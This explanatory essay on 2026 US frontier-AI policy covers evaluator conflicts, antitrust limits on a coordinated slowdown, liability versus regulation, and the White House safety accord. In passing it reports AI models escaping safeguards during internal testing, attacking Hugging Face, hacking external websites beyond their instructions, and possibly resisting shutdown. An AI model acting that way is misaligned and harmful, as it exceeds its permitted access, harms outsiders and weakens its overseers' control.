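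Sacks's spokeswoman had already denied the general charge of a conflict of interest in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (The New York Times, November 2025), saying that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. He may well believe what he says about start-ups, as many investors in them do, but his argument still aligns with his interests, just as he says Amodei's does.

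Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, repeats Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a Utah filing that lists three directors of the group, two of whom are the president and chief operating officer of Sacks's firm, Craft. A Craft spokesperson replied that the firm was neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim found no sign of the money.

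Anthropic's defenders can have financial interests too. Fortune (2025) reported that when Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in October 2025, he disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, had put money into the company.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Sacks's most specific complaint about conflicts of interest concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers are at risk of losing control of their models. Amodei named it in September as the kind of group that should place evaluators inside companies. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

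Anthropic and METR have a financial link through Jaan Tallinn. He is an investor in Anthropic and directs some of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR lists grants recommended by that fund among its sources of support. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first major funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor, which makes the link a little closer. Townhall also points to Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to AI safety causes, but mistakenly states that he led that round. The announcement lists him as a participant.

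METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its many other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It does make heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. But the ban on employees' donations doesn't cover investors, so Tallinn's connection remains. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it harder to describe as Anthropic's private inspector.

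Legislators should care about these ties even without evidence that METR has favoured Anthropic, because capture can make inspectors lenient as well as make rules too strict. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane then killed 346 people. Congress could bar evaluators from taking money from a developer's investors, or pay evaluators from a common fund that no developer controls.

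Sacks told Bloomberg on 14 September that transparency and auditing standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of every AI company, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). An audit by an independent body costs about as much as one by METR. His support for one suggests he thinks some fixed costs are worth paying and objects mainly to heavier duties and to the people who would carry them out.

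### Is the lost competition worth more than the safety?

The market was concentrated before Congress passed any safety law. Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly, and Amodei attributes the concentration to the enormous computing power that frontier models need. If they are right, removing a $5 million compliance requirement would do little to help a challenger that has to raise $1 billion for development. A long licensing queue could matter much more. Sacks's comparison with the FDA is fair for any system in which approval takes years, but less fair for a 30-day test of a handful of frontier models.

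Still, concentrated markets are where a further loss of competition does the most harm. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier AI and a safety law raises prices by 1% by weakening competition. Customers would lose $2 billion a year. To make up for that, the law would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, since

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

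If prices rose by 10%, the reduction in risk would have to be 2 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a published safety plan. Nobody has good estimates of either the price effect or the risk reduction, but the calculation shows why the same argument can be weak against SB 53 and fairly strong against a slow licensing system.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can push companies into a race to the bottom, so more rivals would not necessarily make frontier AI safer. But he distrusts Amodei's proposals, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei compared METR's monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervisors get results only because the government can impose serious penalties, which a nonprofit cannot do when it is there at the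 company's invitation.

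## Should rival AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

An agreement between rival companies to slow down would weaken competition on purpose, not just as a side effect, as safety rules might, because the companies would promise not to outdo each other for a time. Amodei proposed such coordination in September 2026 as the second step of his plan, and conceded that some of it was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Trump's officials mostly told the companies to slow down separately if they were so worried. Doing so is legally safe, but a company that slows down alone may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

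### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", so once a plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, the court does not consider justifications for it. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, for example, they cannot defend themselves by arguing that people were eating too much of it. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, since it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

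A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by deciding otherwise. AI may be different, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the company responsible. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this kind of reason, but a company's lawyers could not rely on it.

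The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that pauses on its own has agreed to nothing, so Section 1 does not apply. A signed pause among several companies carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and tell it when to stop, though one company's failed test might then hold up another's product. A pause needs commitments, notifications, checks and penalties to hold, and Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these to prove an agreement.

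### What rivals can already do together

Competitors may legally share a good deal of safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, issued a statement on exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Anthropic about a way to bypass a model's safeguards, but it would be legally riskier for OpenAI to offer to hold its next model until March if Anthropic did the same.

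Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act only partially protects joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying research venture, and members that notify the agencies face only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act generally does not cover an agreement that restricts members' research outside the venture, and a slowdown is more or less that kind of agreement.

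Rivals are also allowed to write technical standards together, and a common test for dangerous capabilities would probably be lawful. But some of them could use the standard against the others. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. Similarly, AI companies that don't publish their models' weights might write a safety test that no open-weight model could pass.

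Companies have had less official advice on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' general guidelines on such collaboration. Under Trump, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

### The exchange of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The word "conversations" understates what the essay covers, because Holland & Knight's summary of it includes possible limits on training compute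 and on using AI to improve AI, which companies cannot impose just by talking.

In the 13 September post that Townhall quoted, Sacks replied that the companies should "go ahead" and slow down without a suspension of antitrust law or an approval regime for everyone else. According to 凤凰网, he told Bloomberg the next day that making a safe product was a basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be using it to bargain for an exemption.

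Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected on 13 September. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere is a smaller competitor with an obvious interest, but it is also the sort of company antitrust law exists to protect.

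OpenAI distanced itself from the request. Altman said on 14 September that the company did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start work, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 15 September Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Under current law, Lehane is probably right that companies can discuss safety without a waiver, and Amodei is probably right that they would need one to agree on limits.

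Ferguson, speaking the same day at Georgetown University, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would add to that protection. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy. Regulation and an exemption together would be worse for competition than either alone, but they are also partly substitutes, since a law requiring every company to wait would leave them little to agree about.

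The Justice Department was more accommodating. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that it might update the 2014 statement to deal with AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI a day later. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They will have to prove that the companies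 made an agreement, and it is not obvious that several executives publicly praising the same idea amounts to one.

The suit seeks triple damages, which explains some of the companies' nervousness. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a three-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. They would have lost

50 million × $20 × 3 × 0.05 = $150 million,

and the companies would owe $450 million.

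Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump announced the voluntary accord on 29 September, with six rival companies agreeing to meet regularly on safety standards. The administration was evidently willing to let rivals meet, but it disliked the exemption they wanted. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and described the exemption they sought as broad. Mondaq attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to Ferguson; in business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors.

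### Who could grant a waiver?

Amodei wrote as if the government could simply issue an antitrust exemption. The agencies can promise not to sue, for instance in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. But private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The Supreme Court also said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval from officials is no defence, after oil companies argued that the government had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices.

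The executive branch has one stronger tool, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law Biden used for his reporting rule. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and a company that follows such an agreement has a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used Section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC chairman, now Ferguson, and find that no option less harmful to competition would work. It is unclear whether an AI slowdown would count as national defence.

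Otherwise, a real exemption has to come from Congress. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add one to the defence bill. Other lawmakers doubted that the largest companies should have it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Antitrust specialists mostly side with the doubters. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the FTC and the antitrust division under Biden and disagree with Ferguson on most other issues, both argued that existing law was enough. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One feared that Congress would write rules that the technology would soon make obsolete, and that if safety could justify a loss of competition, other social and economic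 goals would soon be used to justify it too.

### A game with two companies

The officials' answer assumes that a company can slow down alone. Suppose companies A and B have each finished a powerful model and must choose whether to wait 90 days before using it for research or to race by using it immediately. If both wait or both race, each earns $10 billion over the 90 days, before counting any danger. If only one races, it takes $6 billion of business from the other. Each company that races also adds $4 billion to the expected losses of both A and B, for example by creating a 4% chance that each loses $100 billion.

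| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $0, B earns $12 billion |
| **A races** | A earns $12 billion, B earns $0 | A earns $2 billion, B earns $2 billion |

Company A is $2 billion better off racing whatever Company B does, because racing gains or keeps $6 billion of business and adds only $4 billion to A's own expected losses. B reasons the same way. So both race and earn $2 billion each, though they would have earned $10 billion each if both had waited. If racing is worth *g* in business and adds *c* to a company's own expected losses, the company races whenever *g* is greater than *c*. But both companies would prefer that neither race as long as *c* is above zero.

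"Just do it" works if *c*, the danger's cost to each company, is greater than *g*, the business a company puts at risk by waiting. If *c* were $7 billion instead of $4 billion, A would earn only $9 billion by racing alone and would choose to wait. Liability, which Sacks prefers to regulation, would work by raising *c*. A shorter wait would lower *g*. At the same rate, a 14-day wait would put about $0.9 billion of business at risk instead of $6 billion. This fits Anthropic's choice to try a 14-day wait on its own while asking for a law that requires 60 to 90 days.

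Restraint without an agreement can also last if the companies face the same choice every quarter and each waits as long as the other does. A company that races gains $2 billion once, but its rival then races too, and both earn $8 billion less in every later quarter. Antitrust law generally allows companies to behave alike if they haven't agreed to do so. But this kind of restraint works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and a company can easily hide how it uses a model internally. It also fails if one quarter's lead is decisive. A decisive lead is more likely once AI speeds up its own development, so restraint without an agreement is least dependable in the situation Amodei fears most.

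### What a waiver or a law would change

| Change | What A earns by racing while B waits | Does A wait? |
|---|---|---|
| None ("just do it") | $12 billion | No |
| Waiver for conversations only | $12 billion | No |
| Waiver for a binding agreement with a $3 billion penalty | $9 billion | Yes, if it has signed |
| Law with a $3 billion fine | $9 billion | Yes, as would any other company in the same position |

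Talks alone don't change the payoffs, and A could promise to wait and then race. Talks matter more if one careless company is enough to cause the disaster. Suppose the danger costs each company $7 billion whether one of them races or both do. If B waits, A earns $10 billion by waiting and $9 billion by racing. If B races, A loses $3 billion by waiting and earns $3 billion by racing. Each company then wants to wait, but only if it is sure the other will too. Talks and outside evaluators could provide that assurance, and the companies may not need a waiver for most of this work.

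In the original game, the companies need a penalty, which means a binding agreement. Courts are also most likely to condemn this version, because it can harm customers without making anyone safer. If racing posed no danger but cost each company an extra $1 billion in computing, A and B would still gain by agreeing to wait, and their customers would get worse models for the same price. The written agreement could look exactly the same as one made to avoid a real danger.

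A law avoids this difficulty. Felstead notes that obeying a legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy, and a legislature can consider the danger to the public, which the companies' profits don't reflect. A law also covers companies that would never have signed. Amodei agrees. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative against his plan, quotes him as writing that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method. Officials who oppose both the waiver and the law are left with the first row of the table, unless they can make racing less attractive some other way.

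### A duopoly or "ferocious" competition?

How much a company loses by slowing down depends on its competitors, and officials have described the level of competition differently. Sacks said in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly. In August, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly might squeeze AI developers or a company might buy control of something they all need. He would not say whether four or five large developers were enough, but he thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling.

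The Justice Department has also tried to both support the industry and police it. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration, and that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

The available market shares support parts of both descriptions. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The three largest alone give

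40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770,

and the merger guidelines that Ferguson kept in force in 2025 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. An even duopoly would score 5,000. Among consumers the leading pair is different. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, gave ChatGPT about 65% of visits to AI chatbots in January 2026, Google's Gemini about 21% and Claude about 2%.

So "duopoly" leaves out Google, which is too large to ignore in either market. Ferguson's word fits the speed of change. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had half of business spending in 2023, so it lost almost half its share in two years. These figures are about a year old and may already be wrong, given how fast the market changes. Some of the companies also own parts of others. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, as aicentral notes, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

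If competition is fierce, *g* is large and "just do it" is a lot to ask. A duopoly would make a joint slowdown easier to keep, because two companies are easier to monitor than five, and if the others were months behind, both could wait 90 days without being overtaken. Customers would also have fewer alternatives. But a duopoly would not protect a company that slowed down alone, because the other company is the competitor most likely to take its business. If Sacks is right about the market, Anthropic has more reason to want OpenAI's commitment before it waits.

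## Can liability, market pressure and self-policing keep frontier models safe?

A company will slow down on its own if racing would cost it more than waiting. Sacks thinks the potential losses from racing are already large enough. In his post of 13 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Townhall also quoted his argument that the market punishes models that behave unpredictably, so trading some power for reliability was good business after the attack on Hugging Face. He told CBS News that "it is on them to make their products safe", and that companies unable to do so should make way for others.

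Trump relies on the companies' self-interest too. He said that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake", and that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

### What liability does well

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. In principle, officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile, because the company compares the cost of each one with the damages it would avoid.

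*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know their unreleased models better than any official does, which favours liability. Liability is also usually cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident, though supervising a handful of large developers need not cost much. Sacks's argument is weakest on whether developers could pay and whether victims would sue.

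### A $15 million precaution

A company can't pay more than it owns, so it will treat any liability greater than its assets as equal to them, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed.

Suppose a developer could spend $15 million a year on better containment for its agents, which would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.8%. Expected harm would fall by

(0.01 − 0.008) × $10 billion = $20 million,

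so the precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, a company able to pay the full $10 billion would buy it, because it would save $20 million in expected damages. A company with $2 billion in assets would save only 0.002 × $2 billion = $4 million, so it would keep its $15 million and take the risk. It would need $7.5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

A negligence rule gives the smaller company a stronger incentive to buy the precaution. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the accident happens. The company therefore compares the precaution's $15 million cost with its whole expected payout of $20 million (1% of $2 billion).

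| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $4 million, so it doesn't buy | $20 million, so it buys |
| $10 billion or more | $20 million, so it buys | $100 million, so it buys |

These figures hold only if victims win every case they should. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the harm and proving their case, every saving in the table would halve. The smaller company would then skip the precaution under either rule, and the larger one would skip it under strict liability.

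The leading developers can afford a $10 billion judgment. Investors paid about $81 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, the Associated Press reported. But Amodei fears an attack that would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the accident in the example cost $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth up to $2 billion a year to society, but under strict liability it would be worth only $200 million a year to a company with $100 billion in assets.

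A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, since the share price would probably collapse after a disaster. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing, about 80% of it non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, its computing suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left. The article also makes the more basic objection that nobody could compensate victims after an existential catastrophe.

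Liability gives start-ups the weakest incentive to take precautions. Under strict liability, a company with $50 million in assets would save only $100,000 from the same precaution. Yet start-ups are the small challengers that Sacks wants to protect from the fixed costs of regulation. Their weak incentive matters little while their models are harmless, but much more if a small company trains a dangerous one.

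### Insurance as a partial remedy

Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance and a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that either requirement could keep companies with few assets out of the market. Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful it is. Otherwise the company can take less care because the insurer will pay for the harm.

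*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer by default. An insurer that inspected laboratories and refused cover to careless ones would do much of a regulator's job.

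Governments can also combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability deters less when companies can't pay or victims don't sue. Sacks complained of an approval process that "supersedes product liability", but Amodei would keep companies liable even when they had complied with the rules.

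### When the victim is not a customer

Market pressure works best when the customer is the one harmed. If a coding agent deletes a bank's files, the bank can switch suppliers. Trout argues that the market adds much less discipline for catastrophic harm to outsiders. Two OpenAI models escaped the safeguards on an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, which was an outsider in this case rather than a customer.

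Trout also gives reasons why AI companies may invest too little in safety. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part of that loss.

OpenAI's decision to halt a model in September is some evidence for Sacks's view. But if Altman and Brockman are right that the halt hurt the company's competitive position, market pressure worked against caution, at least in the short run.

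Some harm never reaches a court because nobody knows who caused it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from the problem of a defendant who can't pay. A rich company can escape liability this way as easily as a poor one. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations targeted by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing never noticed. Developers disclosed many of this year's incidents themselves, but a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. Liability would therefore work better alongside compulsory incident reporting, which California already has and the White House left out of its recommendations to Congress.

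### Would an American court make a developer pay?

Software companies have been unusually hard to sue in the United States. Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's action plan, explained why in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Most tort law, the law of compensation for harm, deals with physical damage. Lawyers have struggled to say how careful a programmer should be, and users accept contracts in which the developer disclaims liability. Since 1998, influential guidance for judges has recommended assessing a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. A claim that a model was badly designed may therefore resemble a negligence claim, even if it is called product liability.

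In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, which leaves courts with few findings or precedents to follow.

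In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. OpenAI argued in part that he had misused the product. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Developers therefore face legal risk, but the private suits are about harm to users, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

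An outsider attacked by a developer's own agent would have a reasonable negligence claim, because there is no malicious user to blame. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a high-risk agent's harmful act is the very risk its developer created by building it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is more doubtful, because a developer might not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. Each incident that developers disclose weakens that defence. It would be particularly awkward for Anthropic, which reportedly warned investors in a draft prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown".

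Proving what went wrong may be harder. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that existing negligence and product law supplies the basic tools for AI cases, but it gives the example of Uber's fatal test-car crash in Arizona in 2018, where even a detailed investigation may not show whether the human supervisor, the sensor programming or the wider system was at fault. Fault could be even harder to establish when a group of agents acts together. American courts also often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which could make up most of the damage from a cyberattack.

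A victim's claim against the developer is weakest when a criminal uses the model, because a court may decide that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer using this defence would have to identify the user and show that the user had bypassed the model's safeguards. The developer might also have to show that those safeguards were adequate. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer who carelessly made a model easy to exploit may still share the blame. Both are reasonable readings of existing legal principles, but neither guarantees that a victim would be compensated.

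### The White House's shield for misuse

Sacks's example was a product that "enables" a damaging cyberattack, which most naturally means someone else carries it out. Yet in March 2026 the White House recommended barring states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so if "penalising" includes damages awarded in court, the recommendation would remove much of the legal exposure that Sacks says makes regulation unnecessary. The conflict is smaller if the term covers only fines.

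Companies have asked for such protection. In March 2025 Google told the administration that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, Ball makes the best case for limiting AI developers' liability for what their customers do. He compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, whose providers have little or no liability for how customers use them. He argues that a company whose models supported most of the economy could not bear the risks of every business that used them. Ball would still hold developers liable for their own conduct, such as when a model escapes from internal testing and starts scamming people. On that view, OpenAI would still be liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

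Electricity is an imperfect comparison because a power company can't tell whether a customer is forging banknotes, while a developer can train a model to refuse to write an attack. Much of the fear about weapons and cyberattacks is also about misuse. Suppose that half of the risk removed by the $15 million precaution came from misuse. If developers were shielded from liability for misuse, the precaution would save even the company that could pay damages in full only $10 million under strict liability, which is less than it costs, so the company would stop buying it.

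Officials may reasonably hesitate to make liability much stronger. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty in American tort law left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Liability heavy enough to deter a catastrophe could cost developers far more than publishing a safety plan does. The officials' approach puts little burden on companies partly because current liability is limited.

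### Europe's stricter rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the choice that Sacks recommends, which is only partly correct because the EU also regulates frontier models directly.

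Someone harmed by a defective product in the EU has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability, and it can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. These rules would remove several of the obstacles American victims face.

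But only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. Companies can't claim, so the directive wouldn't help Hugging Face or a bank that lost $1 billion in an outage. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, and a maker can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive will probably help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot much more than the victims of a large cyberattack. It also doesn't help victims when the company responsible can't afford to pay.

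### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to police themselves. Trump signed the one-page accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

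Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. It describes "four layers of controls and audits". The table lists these alongside the closest promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. The dates come from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and Clayton's task force, reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

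| Layer | Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December | Nearest 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop them from hacking | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Test models before release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | None |
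| External auditor | Have an independent body assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Let outside experts do some of the testing |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't bind companies in any other way on its own. PYMNTS noted that it contains no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and help choose the testing method. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

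It is hard to say how much the accord changed. The Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. AI Central's claim that every signatory already operated all four layers seems too strong, since the companies would then probably not have needed until 31 December to hire an auditor. More likely, they had paid outsiders to test their models but not to check the companies' own controls.

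Of the six companies, all but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Longterm Wiki's summary lists cybersecurity safeguards, research into weapons risks and ways of marking AI-generated content, and notes that companies had no legal obligation to comply. The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The new accord therefore goes further on companies' internal practices but provides for less public disclosure. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had separately agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test major models before and after release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models*, though that agreement was not binding either.

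Critics at the time wanted enforceable measures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between companies. The accord could still have indirect legal effects. A court might treat controls that six rivals have adopted as evidence of reasonable care, and the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise.

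On 16 October three federal agencies published more detailed standards, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing agents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, expect them to find security holes, and build ways to shut them down quickly. Clayton's task force has also said that reporting and fixing safety incidents is a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report.

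### The FTC's investigation

The day after the accord, the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), the companies had disclosed that their agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked external websites. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau, but said they had accessed only public information. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

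Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reported that the agency also wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. AI Central expected METR to receive demands too, because METR had audited several of the incidents.

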